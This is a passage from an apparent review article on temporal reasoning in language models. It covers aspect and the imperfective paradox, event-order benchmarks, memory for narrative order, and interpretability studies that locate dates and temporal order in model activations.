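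The main problem is that the comparison relates the seven models' mistakes to vectors from BERT-base, an older and much smaller model that never answered the questions. BERT's vectors for "was building" don't show what Llama encodes about the phrase.

The correlation is also fragile because it is based on four data points. Averaged over the seven models, the bias rate was 0.93 for change of state, 0.91 for consumption, 0.90 for creation and 0.84 for motion. Three of the classes have almost the same rate, so the correlation depends heavily on motion. That class has eight verbs, which give 56 answers across the seven models, and the difference between motion and creation comes to about four answers. The motion class also includes "catch" and "locate", which are not obviously verbs of motion.

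Even with the right model and more verbs, this similarity would not measure the relevant distinction. "Was building" and "built" use different words, so any model will give them somewhat different vectors, just as probes can identify tense from the words alone. The same is true of "was running" and "ran", even though someone who was running did run. To solve the paradox, a model has to combine the progressive with telicity (whether the event has an endpoint) and infer that the event may be incomplete. The analysis could not detect this combination because it left out all the verbs without an endpoint.

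Some evidence points the other way. Yuxi Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2's vectors did not follow the pattern the paradox predicts. GPT-2 is also an old model, so this result doesn't settle the matter for Llama or Qwen either.

A proper test would examine the internal activations of the model that makes the mistakes. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 would suit this because their weights are public and their bias rates are 0.53 and 0.09, respectively. Researchers could train a probe on sentences that make clear, in varied words, that someone finished something, that they gave it up, or that the outcome is unknown. They could then apply the probe to the activations at the full stop in "The carpenter was building a gazebo."

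The probe would be most informative on items where the smaller model wrongly answers "True". If it returned "finished" for these items, the model would be representing the event wrongly. If it returned "open", the information would be present but the answer would not reflect it, as Ma and Miyao claim. The researchers would also need to change the activation. Moving it towards "open" should change the answer from "True" to "Unknown" for the gazebo, but the answer should stay "True" for the athletes who were running. If both answers changed to "Unknown", the intervention would only have made the model more likely to answer "Unknown" in general, as the counterfactual prompt did.

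Pairs with the same verb would make the test stricter. "Anna was swimming in the lake" means that she swam in the lake, while "Anna was swimming across the lake" leaves open whether she got across. A probe that had learned only a list of verbs could not distinguish these two sentences.

### What people conclude

All of these scores depend on labels from linguistic theory, and ordinary readers often disagree with those labels. In *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024) asked 108 native English speakers whether one sentence necessarily follows from another, for instance whether "I ate a strawberry" must be true if "I was eating a strawberry" is true. Participants answered on a slider from a definite "No" to a definite "Yes", and each saw about half of the 50 phrases.

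For activities such as listening to music, nearly everyone answered "Yes", as the theory predicts. The exception was "enjoy your company", on which people disagreed. Someone who was enjoying your company until you insulted him might deny afterwards that he enjoyed it.

The theory predicts "No" for telic phrases, but answers leaned strongly towards "No" for only 4 of the 30: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. Answers leaned towards "Yes" for 12 of the 20 accomplishments, including eating a strawberry. One participant reported considering how likely the person was to finish, and people are much more likely to finish eating a strawberry than writing a novel.

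These readers therefore made much the same assumption as the small models, that events are usually completed, but they made it selectively. The models were hardly selective, with an average bias rate across all seven of at least 0.84 for every class of verb. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that their dataset doesn't record how likely each event is to be interrupted, which one would need to know to compare models with people. They also have no human score for their 400 items, because the three native speakers they recruited rated the quality of the sentences and not the conclusions.

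The instructions also differed, in that the models were told to reason as strict logicians while the participants were told to use their best judgement, even though the question contained the word "necessarily". It is fair to count "True" in group C as an error given what the prompt asked for, but that answer may still match how people read.

Pruś and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Its probability was split between answers for only 3 phrases, while people were divided over far more. For returning home and reaching the summit, it gave by far the most probability to "Yes", although these were among the phrases for which people most clearly answered "No".

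In a follow-up, *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025) tested whether people answer "Yes" because no interruption comes to mind. They added an interruption to each of 44 phrases, such as a bird flying down and stealing the strawberry. About 50 people judged each sentence.

Answers moved significantly towards "No" for almost half of the accomplishments and nearly all of the achievements. Answers for activities stayed the same, except for "cook at home", which also moved towards "No", probably because an interrupted cook leaves an unfinished meal. Answers for "write a novel" didn't move because most people had already rejected it. People stayed divided on other accomplishments for different reasons. Some still accepted "I read a book" after learning that the reader had lost interest and never finished the last chapter. Some accepted "I walked up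 a mountain" from a walker who sprained an ankle before reaching the top, perhaps because "up a mountain" can describe where the walk took place.

People don't uniformly reject the simple past even after an explicit interruption, which is a further reason for caution about group A. "False" is a safer answer for some verbs than for others. The telic verbs in ImperfectiveNLI include "read", "climb" and "hike", which resemble the phrases that divided people. "Sweep" and "polish" are also doubtful, since someone can sweep for a while without finishing. The verbs without an endpoint include "cook", "shrink" and "grow".

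Pruś and colleagues also tested GPT-4, asking each question 100 times at each of three settings for randomness. The table gives the average share of "Yes" answers for some of the phrases:

| Phrase | Without context | With an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0% | 0% |
| eat a strawberry | 94% | 0% |
| boil a lobster | 79% | 0% |
| peel an orange | 50% | 0% |
| read a book | 0% | 85% |
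| study history | 25% | 100% |
| cook at home | 100% | 65% |
| listen to music | 100% | 100% |

Over all 20 accomplishments, GPT-4's average share of "Yes" answers fell from 38% to 5% when the sentence reported an interruption, so it clearly took the interruption into account. Its task was easier than that of the seven small models, because "No" was correct both when the event had failed and when its outcome was unknown. Still, its answers show that not all language models ignore a stated interruption.

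In the interrupted sentences, GPT-4's answers matched the theory more closely than people's did. Without context, they matched neither the theory nor people's answers consistently. Some answers also changed in the wrong direction. Studying history has no endpoint, so an interruption should make no difference, but "Yes" answers rose from 25% to 100%. For "read a book", they rose from 0% to 85% when the sentence added that the reader never finished. GPT-4 may then have taken "I read a book" to mean only that some reading took place, as some people did. A model that reliably combined telicity with the progressive should not vary this much from phrase to phrase.

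### Stories and videos

A short sentence often doesn't show whether an event was completed, but a story can. Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, used five-sentence stories about people with goals. In one, Sam is too afraid of monsters to sleep until his father gives him a blanket he says is magic. The researchers asked six models whether "Sam was sleeping well" means that "Sam slept well", with and without the story, and added "Unsure" as a third answer.

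Including the story helped GPT-4o the most, raising its F1 score from 0.37 to 0.69 for "True" and from 0.50 to 0.64 for "False". The smaller Llama model's score for "True" fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The labels come from annotations of the stories, so a low score without the story may partly reflect missing information.

The example is also an imperfect case of the paradox because sleeping has no endpoint, so someone who was sleeping well did sleep well, at least for a time. Vallurupalli and Ferraro treat the two sentences as different because they want to know whether Sam achieved his goal of sleeping through the night. Their test therefore requires understanding the story as well as the meaning of the verb form.

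The researchers also asked directly whether each version of the outcome was true in the story. The correct labels for the two versions usually agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o's answers agreed less, with a kappa of 0.63, and the researchers describe the model as more cautious in subtle cases. When the story shows what happened, the choice between "slept" and "was sleeping" matters less than in an isolated sentence.

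A video can show the endpoint of an event directly. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025) introduces Perfect Times, a benchmark built from 400 clips of everyday activities, each about 30 seconds long. It has 3,739 multiple-choice questions in English, Italian, Russian and Japanese, such as what the person was doing after taking a cup from somewhere. Of the three wrong options, one gives the right action in the wrong verb form ("drank" for "was drinking"), one gives a different action from the video, also in the wrong form, and one gives an action that isn't in the video.

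People answered 93.36% of the questions correctly. The best result among six models was 46.99%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in Russian; guessing would give 25%. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose completed actions over ongoing ones, which resembles the bias in the text experiments.

But the answer options make it difficult to tell what the benchmark measures. Two of the four match the verb form in the question, and one of those two describes an action that never occurs. Someone could always answer correctly by matching the forms and ruling out the absent action, without noticing when anything ended. Matching the forms and then guessing would score 50%, but no model scored that high, so the models evidently did not use this shortcut. In English, GPT-4o chose an option in the wrong form 53% of the time.

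Choosing the wrong verb form doesn't always mean misjudging the event, either. If someone in the video opens a door, "The person was opening the door" can be true of the same moment, even though it is the wrong answer to "What did the person do?" GPT-4o also saw only one frame every three seconds, so it could have missed the moment when an action ended. It would be better to ask whether the door is open at the end of the clip, because the answer depends on whether the person finished opening it, not on the verb form.

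## How do models tell which event came first?

In "She left after he called", the text mentions her leaving first, but the call happened first. Readers work out the order of events from several sources:

| Source | Example | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | He called. She left. | The call, unless something suggests otherwise |
| Connective | She left after he called. | The call |
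| Sequence of tenses | She left. He had called. | The call |
| Causal knowledge | The glass broke. Tom dropped it. | The drop |
| Dates | She left in 2021. He called in 2019. | The call |

Text order matches event order only in the first example. The list also leaves out a rule from the annotation guidelines in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), that people report or remember an event after it has happened, even if the text mentions the reporting or remembering first, as in "Anna recalled the fire". The same guidelines require annotators to answer "too hard to tell" if their only evidence is the events' position in the story or a plausible sequence of events.

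Stories describe most events in the order they happened, so a model that used only an event's position in the text would often get the order right. Researchers therefore have to find out both whether a model tracks position and what it does when position is misleading.

### Remembering the order of a novel

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, tested models' memory for where passages appeared in a long text. They put all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 60,000 words, into the prompt, with chapter numbers, dates and similar markers removed. They then added two 50-word passages copied from the novel, and the model had to choose the one that had appeared first.

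They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter counterpart. They gave each model every pair twice, with the labels A and B swapped, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. For comparison, they recruited 97 people through Goodreads, an online community of readers. All had finished the novel within the previous 30 days and had answered at least three of four questions about its plot correctly. Each person judged about ten pairs.

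People were near chance on passages close together and did better as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern, reaching at least 70% on the most distant pairs. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, while the larger model beat people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. But people answered from memory, while the models had the full text in their prompt. A simple text search would find both passages and score 100%, so the models evidently locate them much less precisely.

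A model could solve this task by storing the position of each passage or by reasoning about the plot, for example by inferring that the discovery of a body comes before the arrest. To tell these apart, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked about the shuffled order, where the plot is almost no help. They made four shuffled versions with 600 pairs each, and neither model's accuracy changed significantly. The models are also unlikely to have relied on having seen the novel in training, because they can't have seen the shuffled versions.

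### Finding the position code

The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a value vector v for every token. Its output at token t is a weighted average of the value vectors up to that point:

o_t = Σ a_ts v_s, summed over all tokens s up to t,

where the weights a_ts add up to 1 and determine how much attention each earlier token gets. The model keeps the value vectors from the novel, so its heads can draw on them when a passage reappears in the question.

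Pink and colleagues compared what each head had stored with what it retrieved. They averaged the head's value vectors over a passage's tokens in the novel, then averaged its outputs over the same passage's tokens in the question. To find a direction that represented position independently of the story, they gave the models 60,000 random English nouns. Such a list has no plot or changes of topic, so little except position differs systematically between 50-word stretches. For each head, they took the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most, and oriented it so that later passages had higher values.

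They then tested these directions on five other texts: the four shuffled novels and a transcript of a debate in the House of Commons. They sorted the passages by their values along the direction and compared the result with the true order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If four passages come out in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A random order gives a τ of about zero.

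A head that retrieves position should order the passages correctly, along the same direction, both in what it stored and in what it later retrieved. Without the check on what was stored, the search would also pick up heads whose output reflects position only because an earlier layer had already added it to the passage in the question. In each model, one head scored far above the others: head 11 in layer 8 of the smaller model and head 21 in layer 14 of the larger one.

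When a passage reappears in the question, the smaller model's head puts an average of 64% of its attention on the place where the passage first appeared. Suppose the code has the value 2 where passage A first appeared and 8 where passage B did, and the other 36% of the attention goes to tokens with an average value of 5. The head then retrieves 0.64 × 2 + 0.36 × 5 = 3.08 for A and 0.64 × 8 + 0.36 × 5 = 6.92 for B. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3.84, but A still comes first. Passages that were close together have nearly equal values, so a small error can reverse their order, which may be why accuracy rises with distance.

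Llama probably learns the position code in training, since a model with random weights had very little of this structure. The code also doesn't seem to be a by-product of rotary position encoding, the built-in mechanism that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. When the researchers switched this mechanism off and used random tokens, the code became stronger, and its direction in the retrieval head still had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the original one. (Two random directions in the head's 128 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in size.)

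### Removing and amplifying the code

The researchers tested whether the models use the code by deleting the position direction from the output of the retrieval head, as amnesic probing deletes a probe's direction. They did this only at the two passages in the question, so the deletion could not affect how the models had processed the novel. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance.

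In the smaller model, they repeated the test for every head, and only the retrieval head was necessary for high accuracy. In the larger model, they tested 180 heads, and deleting the corresponding direction from some of the others improved accuracy. They also scaled the position component by a constant instead of deleting it, and a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

These interventions come close to meeting Millière's standard for a representation. The code carries information about position, and the model does worse without it. When the code is too weak for the model to answer correctly, strengthening it corrects some of the mistakes.

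Smaller experiments suggest that the mechanism isn't unique to Llama. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each have one head that stands out in the same way. Removing that head's contribution lowered accuracy on texts of about 8,000 tokens from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen.

The head matters less in short texts. When Llama-3.1-8B had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order, removing the head reduced τ from 0.31 to 0.11 with a text of 25,000 words, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 with one of 500 words. The model evidently has other ways to order passages in a short text. This limits what the head can explain about event order, because most questions about it concern texts of a few hundred words or less.

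The code records text order, though the researchers call it "temporal" because it resembles a theory of human memory in which recalling an experience brings back the time at which it happened. The code works even for random nouns, which describe no events. The last chapters of a detective novel often explain what happened on the night of the murder, and the task counts such a passage as late even though it describes earlier events. To say which event happened first, a model would need to override the code there.

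The model could still default to text order when it judges which event happened first, as people do. If so, deleting the position code should make the model more accurate on flashbacks and less accurate on stories told in chronological order. The study tested the model only on text order, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### Thirteen relations between events

Events take time, so "before" and "after" don't cover every case. In 1983, James Allen listed all the ways in which two intervals, A and B, can relate:

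| Relation | Meaning | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends some time before B starts | B after A |
| A meets B | A ends at the moment B starts | B met by A |
| A overlaps B | A starts first and ends partway through B | B overlapped by A |
| A starts B | They start together, and A ends first | B started by A |
| A during B | A starts after B and ends before it | B contains A |
| A finishes B | A starts later, and they end together | B finished by A |
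| A equals B | They start and end together | B equals A |

The first six relations each have a distinct converse, and "equals" is its own converse, so there are thirteen relations in total. "She left after he called" fits more than one of them, because she may have left at the moment the call ended or some time later.

For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 English narratives, most of them set in Bangladesh, and labelled every pair of events with one of the thirteen relations. Only 22 of the narratives mention a year or a day of the month, so a model can rarely compare dates. Half have 17 events or more. The models received a narrative with a list of its events and had to return a complete table of relations. This table has 272 entries for 17 events and 6,006 for 78 events, the most in any narrative.

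The researchers tested five models, several from their makers' lighter and cheaper lines, and let all except Mistral-Nemo reason before answering. "Before" is the right answer for 61% of the pairs, so a model that always gave that answer would be 61% accurate. The main measure is therefore macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all thirteen relations. The same model would have an F1 score of 0.755 for "before" and zero for the other twelve relations, so its macro-F1 would be 0.755 / 13, or 0.058.

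| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs | Pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs | "Always before" on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 45% | 60% | 75% | 59% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 35% | 48% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 33% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 20% | 35% | 59% | 62% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 63% |

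No model matched the accuracy of always answering "before", but formatting errors caused much of the shortfall. If a row of the table had one symbol too many or too few, its symbols could not be matched to pairs, so the researchers' program discarded the whole row. Most of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by one symbol. With a more lenient program that kept every entry whose place was certain, DeepSeek's share of answered pairs rose to 84% and its accuracy matched that of always answering "before", but its macro-F1 rose only to 0.301.

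On the pairs they did answer, DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna were clearly better than the baseline. These pairs come disproportionately from short narratives, though, and are probably easier than the rest. Even on the pairs they answered, Gemini and Qwen did worse than always answering "before".

The models were best at "before", "after" and containment. No model had an F1 score above 0.07 for either kind of overlap, but these relations make up only 2.5% of the pairs. The order of two events can sometimes be inferred from other relations: if a call came before a dinner and the dinner before a storm, the call came before the storm. For pairs at least two sentences apart, only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors were cases where it got two such relations right and still missed the third. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from misreading the text rather than from failing to combine facts.

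Specially trained systems do much better on a simpler task. In *GDLLM*, Zhao, Ning and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and added a second network that relates all the events in a document. Their system reached a micro-F1 of 0.909 on MATRES, a dataset for testing only which of two events started first. This score excludes the label "vague", and common relations dominate it because micro-F1 counts every pair equally. An earlier system built on the much smaller RoBERTa had already reached 0.904, so the high scores probably come more from the training and the simpler task than from what the large model had already learned about event order.

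### Consistent answers and correct ones

If A came before B, then B came after A. Sakhawat and colleagues could check whether the models' answers follow this rule because the table contains an entry for each direction. But this check misses some contradictions. A model could answer that A came before B, B before C and C before A, with every converse correct, even though no timeline fits those answers. The researchers therefore also converted the relations into constraints on the events' starting and ending points and checked whether any timeline could satisfy them all.

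| Model | Pairs with contradictory entries | Complete answers with a possible timeline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 212 of 242 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 138 of 222 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 68 of 207 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 19 of 114 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 90.1% | 1 of 4 |

A model that builds a single internal timeline and reads every answer off it would probably be consistent. DeepSeek's low rate of contradictions is weak evidence of such a timeline, because it wrote both entries in the same response. When it reached the entry for B and A, it could look up its entry for A and B and fill in the converse. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would be a stricter test. Other studies cited by Sakhawat and colleagues found that models change their answers when a question about order is reworded.

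Consistent answers can also be wrong. DeepSeek was wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered. When the researchers used a solver to replace its answers with the nearest set of relations that could fit on one timeline, its accuracy on those pairs changed by less than 0.1 points. A program that assumes events happened in the order they are mentioned would never contradict itself, but it is right only 60% of the time on this dataset.

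The researchers' own labels contradict each other in 32 of the 360 narratives. In each case, they labelled A as meeting B, B as meeting C and A as meeting C, which is impossible because all of B lies between A and C. They have not yet measured how often annotators agree, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

### When the text mentions the later event first

In the same narratives, about 24% of the pairs related by "before" or "after" appear in reverse order. For example, a narrator may describe a job interview and reveal much later that the application had reached the shortlist in July. The models had two cues to position, because the list of events could also put the later event first. On the pairs they answered, the two strongest models had trouble only when both cues were misleading:

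| Model | Neither cue or only one misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91–92% | 74% |
| GPT-6-Luna | stable | 71% |

A model that relied on position alone would get every pair in the last column wrong. These two models must therefore use other cues, such as tense and connectives, at least when they can reason before answering. Gemini's accuracy, however, fell to 38% or lower whenever the list put the later event first, whatever the order in the narrative, so it seems to have relied heavily on the order of the list.

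Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, found a related effect in models that process images. The models saw a sequence of pictures, usually five, and had to judge whether a statement about the order of two events was true. The correct event order came from the pictures, so the researchers could vary the wording of the statement independently. These are the average scores of the five best models, where X is the event that the statement places first:

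| Wording | Order of mention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | matches the stated event order | 63.8% |
| Y after X | reverses it | 59.6% |
| X. Then, Y. | matches | 61.0% |
| Y. Earlier, X. | reverses it | 56.7% |
| X. Y. | is the only cue | 53.6% |

Accuracy was about 4 points higher when the order of mention matched the stated order of events. Song and colleagues call this an iconicity effect and note that people also show it when reading stories. All of these scores are low, given that guessing would score 50% and people scored 82.5% on a sample of the two-event statements. The last row is also hard to interpret, because many readers would accept both sentences in "She left. He called." as true even if he called first, though the order may be misleading.

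The comparison has another weakness. The statements always had "before" or "after" in the middle, so those with "after" always mentioned the later event first. The models may have trouble with the word "after" rather than with the reversed order. Sentences like "After he called, she left" would separate the two explanations, because they use "after" but mention the events in the order they happened.

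An older study, *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), tested whether models would choose "before" or "after" as the missing word at the start or in the middle of a sentence. At the start, they strongly preferred "after", which puts the events in chronological order. In the middle, where "before" would do so, they chose the two words about equally often. A general preference for chronological order would have shown up in both positions. Their preference for "after" at the start may partly reflect how often sentences begin with "after".

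Knowledge of the world can also help a model guess the order of events, such as a trial and a verdict, without relying on the connective. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) removes this help by using invented events, as in "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened", and asking which one started first. It uses 24 connectives, half of which put the earlier event in the main clause and half in the clause the connective introduces. Since either clause can come first in the sentence, a model can't succeed by always choosing the event it reads first.

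### Ordering events from memory

Models can also order historical events without any text to read, if they remember when the events happened. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, collected events from 1750 to 2023 from Wikipedia and asked six models whether one had happened before another. They varied the number of years between the events. In a separate test, the models had to give the year of a single event. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

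| Model | Order, same year | Order, 10 years apart | Order, 100 years apart | Correct year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Command R+ | 52.8 | 57.8 | 70.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 86.6 | 77.0 |

Llama and Jamba were at chance even when the events were a century apart. Gemma 2 never rose above 50% either, but its results and those of Qwen 2.5 are hard to trust because each model's score is exactly the same for gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years. Llama dated about half of the events to the right year, and most of its other answers were fairly close. Those dates would be accurate enough to order almost any two events a century apart, but the model evidently didn't use them when comparing two events.

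The models may have struggled partly because they had to compare the events without first writing down the dates. Writing "1815" and "1914" before answering makes the task much easier. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and many newer ones reason this way by default, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. They still show that a model may be able to retrieve a date without using it to judge order.

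### Looking for "before" and "after" in the activations

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have located the order of events in the activations of a model that reads text. The closest work, *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (Primus and Widmer, 2026), studied AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, three open models that answer questions about audio recordings. It used a method that Raphaela Kang and colleagues had developed for models that process images and video.

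They made pairs of ten-second recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders, for instance footsteps before a vacuum cleaner and a vacuum cleaner before footsteps. The question was always whether one sound occurred before or after the other. While a model processed the first recording, the researchers replaced some of its activations at one layer with those from the second. They measured the effect as

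S = (p₁ − p̃) / (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the correct answer for the first recording, p₂ the probability of that same answer for the second recording and p̃ its probability after the replacement. If p₁ is 90%, p₂ is 10% and the replacement lowers the probability to 30%, then S = 60 / 80, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the model answers as if it had heard the second recording.

In the early layers, replacing the activations for the audio had a strong effect. In the middle layers, replacing those for the names of the sounds in the question was enough. In later layers, the last token of the prompt mattered most. The models therefore seem to attach a time to each sound's name before they compare the two sounds. Replacing the activations for the words "before or after" in the question had almost no effect.

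Primus and Widmer used 30-second recordings with a single sound to find out what the models attach to the names. They grouped the recordings by when the sound occurred, subtracted the mean for that kind of sound from the activations of its name, and averaged the results in each group. The averages formed a curve from early to late, and two dimensions accounted for 84 to 87% of their variation. On recordings of different lengths, the curve fitted the sound's relative position in the recording better than its time in seconds.

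Shifting a name's activation towards the late end of this curve made the models more likely to answer "after", and shifting it towards the early end made "before" more likely. On natural recordings, this reversed 71 to 84% of the answers that had disagreed with the direction of the shift. But the same shifts did not reliably change the times the models gave for when a sound started. The models seem to judge order from a rough position and to use something else for exact times. This fits Kamp's construction, under which a system can in theory represent order without representing dates or durations.

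A recording presents sounds in the order in which they happened, so position in the input and event order are the same. The experiment therefore can't tell whether the models represent one or the other, and in this respect it resembles the experiment with the novel. Text allows a better test, because the two orders can differ:

1. Anna called before Ben left.
2. Anna called after Ben left.
3. After Ben left, Anna called.

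Suppose each sentence comes with the question "Did Anna's call come before or after Ben's departure?" Researchers could replace the activations of "call" and "departure" in the question with those from the prompt for another sentence. If these activations represent event order, exchanging them between sentences 1 and 2 should reverse the answer, because the two sentences mention the events in the same order but describe opposite sequences. Exchanging them between sentences 2 and 3, which describe the same sequence, should not change the answer. If the activations represent only text order, the first exchange should not change the answer and the second should reverse it.

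## Do models track when a fact holds and whether it still holds?

"Maria became mayor after the flood" puts two events in order without dating either. "Maria became mayor in 2021" gives a date, but a reader also needs to know today's date to tell whether 2021 is in the past. A reader can't tell from either sentence whether Maria is still mayor, which is a question of persistence. It is possible to have some of this knowledge without the rest. An archive may contain every election date and nothing about today, while someone who doesn't know when Maria took office may still expect a mayor to serve for several years.

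### Dates in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters encode calendar dates. They used about 37,500 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, 31,300 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They gave the models only the name, title or headline, and trained a probe to predict the date of death, release or publication from the activation of the last token.

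Because a date is a number and not a class, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations, Y the true dates, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. They scored the predictions ŷ with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

which is 1 if every date is right and 0 if the probe does no better than giving the average date ȳ every time. These are the scores on names the probes had not seen, at 60% of the models' depth:

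| Llama-2 model | Deaths | Releases | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 70 billion | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

If the headlines were spread evenly over the decade, the largest model's score would correspond to a typical error of about a year and a half. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests the dates lie roughly along a straight line. Asking the model for the date beforehand made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes less accurate.

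A probe could reach such scores even if the model had no timeline, because the model might have separate features for periods such as the Renaissance and the probe could learn a date for each. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tested probes trained without a whole century of deaths, decade of releases or year of headlines. For each item, they measured the share of other items that the probe placed closer to that item's true date than it placed the item itself. Random predictions would give a share of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the block raised this share only from 0.115 to 0.119 for deaths, from 0.105 to 0.122 for releases and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The probe could evidently place people from a century that was missing from its training. It did less well when a whole type of creative work was left out, and the share rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that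 the model could still have features for periods whose boundaries differ from those of the blocks, which could explain the results.

To test whether the model uses what it encodes about release dates, the researchers picked one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose values correlated with those dates (r = 0.77). They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for the one song, one film and one book they tried. The experiment is small, but it tests whether the neuron affects the model's output, which probing alone cannot show.

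These datasets give each name a single date, but a term of office has a beginning and an end. A model that dates Maria's election correctly may still not represent how long she serves.

### Circles, lines and eras

Time doesn't have to form a straight line inside a model. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several possible shapes. Their prompts described three people doing something at different times, then asked, for instance, who took a bus first. For each shape, they computed how far apart any two dates should be. If the year runs from 0 to 1 and two dates differ by δ, the distance on a circle is

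d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)).

This puts 31 December next to 1 January, and 1 July on the opposite side. The researchers then looked for a linear projection W of the activations x into three dimensions that reproduced these distances, and measured the mismatch on held-out prompts:

S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Days of the year fitted a circle best, and famous events of the twentieth century fitted a semicircle best. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so a day is about as far from a week as a month is from half a year. Results were similar across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. But the scores for different shapes were often close, and the researchers note that the logarithmic spacing may come from the durations they chose for the prompts. The shape also depended on the question. When the researchers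 asked who was born in summer instead of who was oldest, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters.

They then added noise to the date's last token in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 81% of the date questions correctly without noise. Adding noise to only two dimensions of the date subspace lowered its accuracy, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the information in those two dimensions, but it may not depend on the circle. The last token of "the 16th of January" is the name of the month, so the noise may just have made the month harder to identify.

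The prompts about durations come closer to testing persistence. They give the starting date and length of three people's workshops and ask whose ends first. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers found a flat map with duration along one axis and starting date along the other. But the model chose the right person only 30% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored 62%. An orderly map of starting dates and durations is evidently not enough for a model to work out when something ends.

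In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the language of different eras, although they write of an internal "time flow". They had four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answer the same questions in the style of Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern English, and did the same for Chinese. They averaged the activations for each era, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and steered the models along it. When steered towards Early Modern English, Qwen2.5-14B began its advice on how to live with "Thou shalt know thySelfe".

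The researchers also checked whether the models mentioned people or things from after the target era. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, 34% of the mentions were too late when the researchers added a single vector for the era, and 26% were too late when they used the best version of the curve. But in the three models trained to follow instructions, a method without the curve gave the lowest rate, so the evidence for a continuous timeline is mixed. Removing the main components of style from the vectors for the oldest era led to more late mentions, and the researchers concede that period and style are entangled. Their "Modern" English runs from 1700 to the present, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can place an election in 2021 before one in 2024.

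### Past and future, or familiar and unfamiliar?

To tell whether a dated event is past, a model also needs the current date, which it has to take from the prompt or guess from its training data. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that probes on models' activations could distinguish past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

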